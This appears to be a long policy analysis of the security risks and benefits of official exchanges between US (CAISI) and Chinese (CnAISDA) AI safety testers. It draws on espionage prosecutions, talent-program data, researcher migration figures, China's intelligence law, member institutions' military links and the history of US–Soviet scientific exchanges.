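| Invited talk | Xu, GE Aviation | Jet-engine fan-blade technology | 20 years, freed in 2024 |
| Hacking | Safran, a French engine maker | Aviation secrets | Part of the conspiracy case against Xu |
| Smuggling | Hsu, Texas businessman | Nvidia AI chips | Guilty plea |
| Official exchange | None | – | – |

The hacking entry is weaker than the others. The appeals court noted that the jurors had to agree that Xu joined a conspiracy, but not on which acts he or his colleagues carried out.

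No AI case in the table began at an official meeting between governments. The closest precedents are two older cases involving American nuclear scientists, Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee, who both met Chinese weapons scientists in the 1980s.

### What prosecutions cannot show

Far more Americans work with valuable technology than attend meetings with Chinese officials, so employees would dominate the table even if each meeting carried more risk than each employee. The table therefore does not show that employees are the main danger or that official exchanges are safe.

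Suppose 100,000 employees have access to valuable secrets and 1,000 scientists attend official exchanges. Prosecutors win ten cases against employees and one against an exchange participant. Employees account for ten times as many cases, but exchange participants were ten times as likely to be caught leaking (1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000).

Leaks through conversation are also harder to detect, because downloads leave records on a company's network and a chat over dinner usually does not. In an invented example, investigators catch 10 of 100,000 employees and 1 of 1,000 exchange participants leaking. If they catch one in ten employees who leak but only one in fifty participants who do, the true numbers are 100 employees (1 in 1,000) and 50 participants (1 in 20), so participants are 50 times as likely to leak. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Participants who leak could be easier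 to catch than employees who do, because security officers often question travellers after a trip, while an employee who never leaves the office may attract no attention.

With no known meetings between US and Chinese testers to count, the absence of prosecutions is not evidence that such meetings would be safe.

Much of what objectors fear would also be legal. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the information was valuable because it was secret and that its owner had tried to protect it. A CAISI tester who reveals a company's confidential methods may be breaking a separate law that binds federal employees. But she would probably not be breaking the law by mentioning that her team got better results when it gave a model more attempts, or by complaining about her boss. Chinese visitors could collect such remarks for years without giving prosecutors a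 case.

Court cases also involve only the officers whom investigators can reach. Xu was tried in the United States because he agreed to meet his source, Zheng, in Europe. If he had insisted that Zheng return to China, the FBI might have had a cooperative witness but been unable to arrest anyone.

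## Statistics on talent programs and the movement of scientists

Most scientists recruited to China probably accept a better-paid job, tell their employer and take nothing with them, so they never appear in court records. Figures on who moves to China and who turns down an offer are therefore a better guide to recruitment than prosecutions. But these figures miss people who stay in their jobs and pass on information.

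### How talent programs work

A talent program is a state-backed scheme that pays or otherwise rewards scientists abroad for moving to China or working for it. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 under the Communist Party's personnel department. Scientists normally needed a Chinese employer, usually a university, to agree terms with them and nominate them. Some members moved to China full-time, while others kept their posts abroad and worked in China for as little as two months a year.

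Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist in the China Initiative cases, had a three-year contract with Wuhan University of Technology. According to US prosecutors, it promised him up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 for living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return he was to train young researchers, apply for patents and publish in the university's name, and organise international conferences. A talent-program member who organises conferences might invite his own foreign colleagues to China. A US Senate subcommittee that examined talent-program contracts in 2019 found that some had secrecy clauses, and that some members could not leave without the Chinese government's permission.

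The plan's youth branch, mostly for scientists under 40, required a full-time move. It offered funding and benefits to more than 3,500 researchers between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Chinese returnees received the same benefits as foreign recruits, unlike in the main plan, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*.

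China stopped promoting Thousand Talents around 2018, when US investigators were looking into its members. Two years later it revived the effort, mainly through Qiming ("Enlightenment"), a program the industry ministry oversees. Taipei Times (2023), carrying a Reuters investigation of more than 500 government documents, reported typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help buying a home. Qiming recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and, unlike its predecessor, does not publicize the people it selects.

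Local governments add their own money. Wenzhou, an eastern city, can spend up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) on one recruit to a provincial program, including start-up funding and housing. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing for 1,000 top scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in fields including AI.

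Some places also pay for recommendations. In Huzhou, another eastern city, an employer can receive up to 1.5 million yuan, about $210,000, for recommending a successful Qiming candidate. One headhunter's advert promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone whose candidate won a place. If payments like Huzhou's are common, a Chinese researcher who meets a talented American at a workshop may have a reason to recommend her to his employer even if no intelligence officer is involved.

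### Job offers, hidden jobs and spying

It is legal for a Chinese university to offer an American tester a job and for her to accept it, but she breaks the law if she takes her old employer's trade secrets with her or violates export controls.

In undisclosed employment, a scientist keeps her American post and hides a Chinese one from her employer or the agency that funds her. Lying about the job on a federal form can be a crime even if she passes on nothing secret. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also required federal research agencies to bar their own staff from foreign talent programs, so most government researchers would not be allowed to hold such a job even if they disclosed it.

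An intelligence officer who recruits a scientist wants her to stay in her job and report to him. The first approach can look like an ordinary business offer. The Washington Times (2025), drawing on a US counterintelligence report, described a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to advise unnamed clients. The firm was a front for the Chinese military. The same report described a Chinese centre that recruited openly and offered an expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing, free schooling for his family and $550,000 a year in research funding.

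### Who accepts an offer

The best study of a Chinese talent program covers the youth branch of Thousand Talents. Three researchers compared 399 scientists who accepted an offer between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who declined. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, gives their records before the move:

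| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

About 85% of this group accepted, but they had already applied, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an unsolicited offer succeeds. Those who went were good scientists who did not have their own laboratories. By publications, they ranked around the top 15% of young US-based researchers with Chinese surnames, while those who stayed abroad ranked around the top 10%.

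The researchers then matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had remained in academia abroad. The returnees later published 27% more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many on which they were the last author, usually the head of the laboratory. After the researchers accounted for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Matching cannot rule out that more ambitious people chose to return, but the simplest explanation is that China gave them money and students.

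AI testing offers fewer faculty posts, so its nearest equivalent to a scientist without a senior post might be a junior tester with good ideas and too little computing power. A recruiter can often guess from a CV who lacks a senior post, but would find it harder to learn who is short of computing power.

Returns under Qiming, the current program, are harder to measure because it publishes no list of names like the one on the Thousand Talents website, which the youth-branch study used. According to local reports, the city of Zhuji had more than 200 applicants for talent programs, mainly Qiming, in 2022, but only eight successful candidates from the previous year had returned to China. Reuters' sources said that some Chinese scientists feared losing opportunities abroad or attracting American investigators if they joined, and that Chinese chip companies sometimes offered them jobs at the companies'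 overseas operations.

### Where Chinese-trained AI researchers work

The most useful figures on AI researchers come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

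That is about 1.7% a year leaving for China, though with a sample of 100, the six-year loss could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 18%. Over those six years, US–China relations worsened and Chinese AI companies became much more attractive employers. The headcount understates the loss, because two of the ten who left founded start-ups, two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, one of the companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September.

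The United States has clearly kept far more Chinese-trained scientists than the Thousand Talents program has taken away. Chinese students earned about 17% of the roughly 34,000 science and engineering doctorates that US universities awarded in 2020, and about 87% of such graduates have historically stayed, which comes to nearly 5,000 people a year. The youth branch of Thousand Talents made about 500 offers a year, to scientists in many countries. The comparison is rough because many scientists return to China without a talent program. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued that American policy debates focus on the scientists lost and neglect those gained.

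Researchers from China made up 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and half of those presenting in 2025, according to The Economist's data in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled authors employed by Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share employed by American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start.

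At the same time, American AI relies on researchers who came from China. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 27% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study reported in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

These trends weaken one part of the objection to exchanges, because China has less need to recruit Americans for general AI skill when it trains half of the field's leading authors. It could still want to recruit the few people who know how the US government tests AI for dangerous abilities, and NeurIPS figures don't measure that specialty.

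### Do scientific meetings lead to recruitment?

No study seems to isolate the effect of official exchanges on recruitment. Researchers would need lists of attendees, a comparable group who did not attend, and records of both groups' later careers. They would also have to control for existing ties to China, because scientists with friends or co-authors there are more likely to be invited and more likely to move there anyway. Otherwise, they would attribute to the exchanges some moves that would have happened without them.

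The talent-flow data can't show whether technical exchanges help China recruit scientists. All 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample had a paper at the same international conference, so publishing there does not explain why ten left and 87 stayed. Reuters found more than a dozen Qiming adverts on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu, and one on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. Recruiters evidently don't depend on meetings, but a search for adverts would miss a private recommendation made after a workshop.

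There is better evidence that meetings create working relationships. In an experiment that Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published in 2017, organisers at Harvard Medical School randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions where they discussed their research. Two scientists in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two in different sessions. The scientists all belonged to one academic community and were not being offered jobs abroad, so the result is only indirect evidence about recruitment. It does suggest that a short meeting can start collaborations that online profiles do not.

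Even a well-designed study would have trouble finding enough participants to tell whether exchanges make scientists more likely to move to China. If 1% of scientists would move there within six years anyway, and attending an official meeting doubled that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 attendees, and as many non-attendees, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but each meeting between AI evaluators would involve perhaps a dozen Americans.

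### What investigations cost American science

Keeping Chinese recruiters away from scientists also has drawbacks, and the evidence for them is better. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, a period that included the end of the China Initiative. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of this group said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

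The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers ran the survey for an advocacy group founded after the arrest of MIT engineer Gang Chen. Xie and colleagues warned that worried scientists may have been more likely to answer and may have overstated their worries. If frightened scientists were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share who felt unsafe would still be 46%, rather than 72%. Respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence as a cause almost as often as investigations.

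Many more scientists consider leaving the United States than actually leave. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary of the published paper by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI). The number returning to China had already been rising steadily for years before the China Initiative began, so the initiative cannot account for the whole increase. Those who leave are still a small share of Chinese-origin scientists in the country.

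The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign. In August 2018 its director asked universities to look for foreign funding that scientists had not disclosed. By July 2021, the publicly known cases involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% concerned money or activities in China.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares the research output of 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with that of 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Citations fell in both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, the average fall was 0.97 for scientists with co-authors in China and 0.88 for those without. The difference of 0.09, about 9%, is the raw estimate of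 the tensions' effect. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, the estimate was 10%. The number of papers fell by only about 2%.

The 214 known cases equal less than 1% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors, so most of the decline must have come from scientists who were not involved in those cases. In interviews, 12 scientists mentioned lost grants, fewer students from China and reluctance to start joint projects. The pandemic complicates the comparison, but the gap had already begun to open in 2019. The fields with the largest declines also grew more slowly in both countries, so China seems to have been harmed too.

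These results concern life scientists and a far larger campaign than anything likely around a meeting of AI testers. Jia and colleagues also did not estimate how many leaks the investigations prevented, so the results cover the losses but not any security benefit. The results are still a warning about how to manage an exchange. If security officers treated testers of Chinese descent as suspects after a meeting, some would leave, and Chinese recruiters would have an easier job.

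### A few dozen American testers

CAISI is small enough for a recruiter to study everyone in it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million and the full cost of each technical employee at about $350,000. If CAISI spent everything on staff, it could employ about 43 people. If it also paid for computing, contractors and other overheads in the proportions that IFP uses, it could employ about 33, of whom perhaps 30 would be testers. NIST (2026) planned to raise CAISI's core funding to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for about 60 people on the same assumptions. These estimates don't count staff on loan or testers at the NSA and the nuclear laboratories.

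Recruiters can learn about testers from official documents as well as from the testers' papers and talks. NIST named CAISI's chief of staff in public slides in March 2026 and linked to his staff page. Senator Budd's June letter praised CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for leading AI developers, and a foreign recruiter might value them for the same reason.

| What a recruiter wants to know | What is often online | What a meeting might add |
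|---|---|---|
| Who works there | Staff pages, author lists, LinkedIn | Testers who do not publish |
| Who is skilled | Papers, code, talks | Who answers the hard questions |
| Who might leave | Job titles, career history | Complaints about pay, computing or managers |
| How to make contact | Email address | A shared event and a reason to write again |

Few CAISI testers are likely to move to China openly. If all 30 were as likely to go as the Chinese-trained researchers in the Carnegie sample, CAISI would lose about one every two years. Most are probably much less likely to go, since they didn't grow up or study in China. If six testers attended an exchange that doubled their chance of moving, CAISI would lose about one extra person per decade, even at the Carnegie rate.

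Qiming bonuses might tempt some government testers. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, so a typical bonus is worth between 2 and 3.5 years' salary at that level. But American AI companies can also pay more than the government, and a tester could join one without leaving the country.

A meeting is more useful to an intelligence officer than to a talent program. Suppose three of the 30 testers would consider an offer. A headhunter can write to all 30 and lose nothing when 27 ignore him. An officer who approached all 30 would expect some of the 27 to tell their security office, which could expose him and warn the others. He needs to identify the three before he approaches anyone with an offer, and a few days of conversation could help him guess. How often such guesses succeed is unknown, because the available statistics count people who move to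 China, and he would want his recruits to stay at CAISI.

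## Who directs the Chinese participants: laws, affiliations and military-linked research

An intelligence officer trying to learn which of CAISI's testers might be open to recruitment would need help from someone who had met them. Critics concerned about state direction say Beijing could require any Chinese participant to give that help. They cite Chinese law, the institutes' ties to government ministries, and papers that Americans have written with laboratories tied to China's military.

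### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

The usual starting point is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 12 lets them form working relationships with individuals and give them tasks, and Article 10 covers work both in China and abroad. People who help can expect protection and perhaps a reward.

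Other clauses protect citizens. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do. Article 27 allows anyone to report an abuse and forbids retaliation against them.

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) noted that the law gives no explicit right to refuse and that some of its demands are not limited to Chinese citizens. But the law also sets no specific penalty for refusal. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work with discipline by their employer, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, if they have committed a crime, prosecution. The text does not make clear whether a scientist who told an officer he was too busy to help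 would be obstructing intelligence work.

US officials read the duty to cooperate broadly. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates American counterintelligence, warned companies in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that the law creates "affirmative" responsibilities to give Chinese intelligence agencies access or to collaborate with them, though it noted that its summary was not legal advice. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, also found a duty to cooperate, but described the law as partly codifying what the agencies already did.

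Representative Moolenaar's claim that every Chinese national "can be pressured" goes beyond the 2017 law. In the same CBS News interview, he pointed to Hong Kong's national security laws and said that people who do not comply, and their relatives, can go to prison.

Some legal scholars think that people who cite Article 7 read too much into it. Jeremy Daum, of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, argued in 2024 that the law does not oblige every citizen to spy on request. He also thought the wording mattered less than both sides assume, because the Chinese authorities can pressure people with or without it. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a similar point in 2019 in response to a legal opinion, relied on by Huawei, that Chinese law did not force the company to spy. Clarke answered that a company has no dependable way to resist a determined security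 agency, whatever the law. Amnesty International had already argued that a human rights clause did not make up for the draft law's vague terms.

Critics of the broad reading mostly dispute what the law requires, and would not promise that a Chinese scientist could refuse. Moolenaar is probably right that pressure is possible. But a biologist in Beijing, a diplomat or a restaurant owner could be pressured too, so the claim cannot help an American official decide which Chinese testers to meet or what to tell them. It also doesn't show how often officers ask for cooperation.

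A CAISI tester who was born in China and became a US citizen is no longer a Chinese citizen, because China does not recognise dual nationality, so she has no duties under Article 7. Chinese intelligence officers could still put pressure on her parents if they live in China, which is a reason to offer her help and advice.

Two other, more specific Chinese laws might matter more to testers. According to NCSC, companies operating in China must report software flaws to the authorities and may not share them abroad until officials have assessed them. If a joint hacking test found an unknown flaw, a Chinese participant covered by this rule might have to tell Beijing before telling the American participants. Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has also covered any documents or data related to national security, which it does not define. A cautious Chinese tester might therefore refuse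 to discuss unpublished results even without being told to, and the United States would learn less.

### CnAISDA's members and the ministries behind them

The fullest account of CnAISDA is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. They found no sign of a separate budget, staff or research team. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua University's, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who helped introduce it, wrote that it had government support but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

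The money and the supervision are therefore at the member institutions:

| Member | Who stands behind it | Reported military links | On the US Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The state, as a public university | Defence research | Apparently not |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | None widely reported | Apparently not |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed | US allegation of work for customers close to the military industry | Since March 2025 |
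| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, with support from Shanghai | None widely reported | Apparently not |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Its ministry oversees the defence-industry regulator | Apparently not |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industry ministry | An arm that serves the military industry | Apparently not |

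Singer and colleagues noted that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and keep research in line with national goals. This does not prove that the party writes a professor's remarks for a workshop.

CCID is the member with the clearest link to the military industry. It says it provides that industry with testing services and helps turn joint military and civilian inventions into products. It also coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association. CCID has had little to do with AI, and Singer and colleagues called it the most surprising member. They suggested that it might be there for administrative support or to speak for industrial development. An American delegation could reasonably ask why CCID needed to attend a meeting about elicitation.

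In March 2025 the Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department accused BAAI and others in the same group of developing advanced AI and computing for Chinese customers close to the military industry. BAAI objected. A listing does not itself forbid conversation, but Asia Society thought it would make BAAI's participation in official talks awkward.

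Five months earlier, Elmgren and Guest (2024) had recommended BAAI for international cooperation because it had helped bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Their review, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, covered Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British institutes. It also recommended CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua institute and the standards committee TC260, but considered Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institution in Shenzhen that helps to train large models, less suitable because of its close links to the military. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, so at least one friendly government has judged the risk acceptable.

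A member's absence from the list is weak reassurance. Moolenaar complained in November that the Commerce Department had not updated the list in the past year. If he is right, the list could not reflect anything the US government had learned about the other members in that time.

### Travel limits and a think tank linked to state security

Early in 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing. They did not ban travel, but those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. According to other reports that spring, the AI company DeepSeek was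 holding some employees' passports.

If the reports are accurate, objectors have good reason to assume that a Chinese evaluator's account of a meeting would reach the authorities, probably with names, since officials reportedly asked for them. But the evidence comes from companies, and the institutes may have different rules. CnAISDA's leading figures have travelled to Paris and elsewhere to discuss AI risks, presumably with approval.

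The limits also show that Beijing has counterintelligence worries of its own, since officials would have little reason to keep AI researchers at home if they thought those researchers knew nothing Americans would want. That supports the view that the United States has something to gain from meeting them, although the researchers who know the most may be the ones who cannot travel.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) also takes part in the public discussion. Western analysts and journalists have long described this large foreign policy think tank as part of, or affiliated with, China's intelligence ministry, the MSS. CICIR published an essay on US–China relations on 13 May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article that summarised several such pieces, reported that the essay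 used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI is advancing. According to the article, the essay also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective system of governance.

The newsletter described CICIR as one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks and did not mention the MSS. An American tester who relied on that description would not know to be careful with a CICIR scholar at a conference dinner. The essay itself is harder to interpret, because an intelligence service could favour talks out of fear of AI accidents, a desire for access, or both. The warning about Mythos was at least consistent with what the state security minister said publicly four months later.

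University scholars went further than CICIR on testing. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called for technical exchanges on AI safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wanted both sides to share evaluation and red-teaming methods, but wrote that China would not accept being fitted into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. The newsletter stressed that none of these views was official policy. The views differ in detail, but all support dialogue, so they reveal little about how free the writers were to oppose it.

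### How researchers count military links

The most widely quoted figures on American work with military-linked Chinese scientists come from *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Committee staff found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. They classified just over half as involving China's "defense research and industrial base".

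They applied that label to seven kinds of institution:

- organs of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military
- the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close military ties
- a similar group of seven universities linked to the arms industry
- universities that the defence-industry regulator helps to administer
- laboratories with an official defence designation
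- state-owned defence companies
- the intelligence and security services.

A paper therefore counts if a co-author works at one of these institutions, regardless of the paper's subject or the co-author's job there. Suppose a university on the list has 3,000 researchers, of whom 300 work in defence laboratories. If American scientists chose their co-authors there at random, about 10% of the joint papers would involve a defence laboratory, but the committee would count them all. The real share could be much higher than 10%, since Pentagon-funded engineers are likely to work with other engineers.

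The method can also miss links. CCID does not clearly fit any of the seven categories, despite its work for the military industry. In 2018 Alex Joske, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that a number of military scientists had gone abroad under the names of cover institutes. He also counted the papers that scientists in the PLA itself wrote with foreign scientists, a much narrower test than the seven categories. The annual total, across all countries, rose from 95 in 2007 to 734 in 2017.

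A study led by Glenn Tiffert, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, used a test between these two. His team looked for Americans who had published with the Seven Sons and found about 250 papers from 2013 to early 2019, involving more than 100 US institutions. These totals can't be compared directly with the committee's because the researchers searched different databases and years, and not all of them started with Pentagon-funded papers.

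The House Select Committee on China's report cites more than 700 defence-linked papers, while its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800. The report mentions more than 300 grants, but the Associated Press story in The Mining Journal (2025) gives a figure of about 700, worth more than $2.5 billion. Committee staff pointed out that the Pentagon had awarded many of the grants before the period they studied.

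The share of papers with defence ties differs widely between the committee's reports. Its 2024 report covered ten years and nearly 9,000 papers, of which more than 2,000 had co-authors with direct defence ties, according to Kharon's *House Committee*, a summary by a company that sells risk data. That is about 23%, less than half the share in the 2025 report. Collaboration with military institutions might have become more common, but it is at least as likely that staff used a wider definition or better data the second time. The House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (December 2025) again found about half, roughly 2,200 of 4,350 papers. Some of those had authors at the national laboratories, whose staff CAISI works with.

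The counts also come from a small group of specialists. The committee credited Jeff Stoff, founder of the Center for Research Security and Integrity (CRSI), with contributing data. His centre later published its own study, CRSI (2026), which lists China's defence laboratories individually, with their foreign collaborations. Counting by laboratory is a fairer test than counting by university, but agreement between the two projects would not be independent confirmation.

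Two of the committee's case studies are about AI or its institutions. One is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics for making a series of choices under uncertainty, which researchers also use to train AI models. Its authors worked at two American universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. The US Navy partly funded the work through a grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous machines. The committee listed several military uses, including cyber defence and electronic warfare. But anyone can read the paper, so the joint work gave Beihang an advantage only if its researchers learned something not in it.

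In the other case, researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory wrote two papers on neural mechanisms with colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. The laboratory runs a large AI computing platform and a "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks and defences, and its partners include the military's National University of Defense Technology. The concern was almost entirely about the institution, because the papers were about how brains work. Tsinghua is also a partner of the laboratory. Treating every partner of a military-linked laboratory as military-linked would exclude most of China's leading AI institutions.

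Universities often reply that such work is fundamental research, meaning unclassified work that scientists intend to publish. The Mining Journal noted that federal law did not prohibit collaborating with the flagged institutions. The House Select Committee on the CCP rejected the fundamental research defence in *From Ph.D. to PLA*, arguing that openness makes the research easier to exploit.

Its best evidence of harm is a document it attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Institutions tend to overstate the results of projects they want to praise, but this is much closer to proof of a transfer than a shared author list. The Pentagon agreed in December 2025 to assess the damage in selected cases, according to the House Select Committee on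 China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. No findings seem to be public, though they would be more informative than another count.

For a meeting of evaluators, a participant's military links may matter less than the committee's method implies. According to Asia Society, a commission under China's top military body has run teams since 2018 that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. A useful elicitation method could reach the PLA through such a team even if the person who learned it worked at a purely civilian institute.

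### Why some people would meet them anyway

Several people behind CnAISDA were worried about AI before their government showed much interest in the most extreme risks. Singer and colleagues traced the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Chinese academics signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute. That summer, Andrew Yao told an official conference in Shanghai that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI.

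This history is evidence against the idea that Beijing invented the movement to gain access to foreign testers. But Singer and colleagues thought the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, so the government's motives may differ from Yao's. Concern about AI also doesn't prove that a researcher is independent. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, has also written about severe risks from AI accidents, but Elmgren and Guest considered his laboratory a less suitable partner because of its military links.

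Supporters of an exchange add that American testers should want their message to reach the Chinese government. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national committee on AI governance. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and manages an industry alliance through which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made safety commitments. CAICT is one of the members most closely tied to the state, and probably one of the best placed to get a developer to act on a test result.

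Choosing participants therefore involves a trade-off. The earlier illustrative sum started with 10 points for what the United States learns, plus 5 for safer Chinese systems, minus 10 for what China learns. If a well-connected official doubles the chance that a developer fixes a dangerous model, but repeats only published material, the sum becomes 0 + 10 − 10 = 0. If an academic speaks freely but cannot influence any developer, it becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. A delegation with both could do better than either alone, if the academic still spoke freely in front of the official.

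American participants would be under direction too. CAISI's testers are federal employees, so their superiors would approve the agenda and expect a report, and counterintelligence officers would probably want to hear about anyone who asked odd questions. The CIA has also long interviewed American business people and academics who agree to talk about their foreign travel. The main difference is that an American who declines can say so publicly, hire a lawyer and go to an independent court. A Chinese scientist can complain to the authorities under Article 27, but at much greater risk.

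CAISI may also be closer to its country's security agencies than its Chinese counterparts are to theirs. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testing institutes had comparable arrangements for testing models under classified conditions. If the House committee's approach were applied to Americans, CAISI's work with the NSA and the nuclear laboratories would be enough to label its testers as defence-linked. Chinese security officials could therefore raise much the same objection to meeting CAISI, though this does not make the two systems alike.

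Asia Society judges that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, so they have little direct experience to draw on. At a first meeting, CAISI could run a simple test of candour by asking about a weakness it had already found in a downloadable Chinese model. Suppose the Americans think there is a 50% chance that the delegates are under orders to hide bad results. If delegates under such orders would admit the weakness 20% of the time, and others 80%, an admission would lower that chance to 20% and a denial would raise it to 80%. Beijing might expect the question and allow an admission about a model that anyone can test, so questions about models that CAISI has not tested in public would be more revealing.

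## The record of US–Soviet scientific exchanges, 1958–1991

American officials have little experience of meeting Chinese AI testers, but their predecessors hosted Soviet scientists for three decades, knowing that the Soviet government chose these visitors and would question them when they returned. The CIA has declassified part of its internal debate about the visits, so we know what American intelligence officers feared and some of what they later found.

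### How the exchanges worked

The two governments signed their first exchange agreement in January 1958. It covered ballet companies, students and exhibitions as well as science. Moscow also asked for a link between the two countries' academies of sciences, which agreed in 1959 to exchange visits by leading scientists. By the mid-1970s these visits had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). That is equivalent to about 14 scientists staying all year.

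Moscow mainly wanted technology from the exchanges, while Washington's main aim was for Soviet citizens to meet Americans and see how they lived. US officials therefore often withheld approval of technical visits until Moscow accepted cultural ones. In May 1972 the two governments added a broader agreement on science and technology, one of 11 that Henry Kissinger hoped would improve relations.

Soviet officials chose delegates for their usefulness and did not always ask whether they wanted to go. *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*, an early article by Coriden in the CIA's in-house journal, describes a Soviet scientist who answered a summons to Moscow without even a toothbrush. Officials told him to buy what he needed for a three-week trip to the United States that began the next morning.

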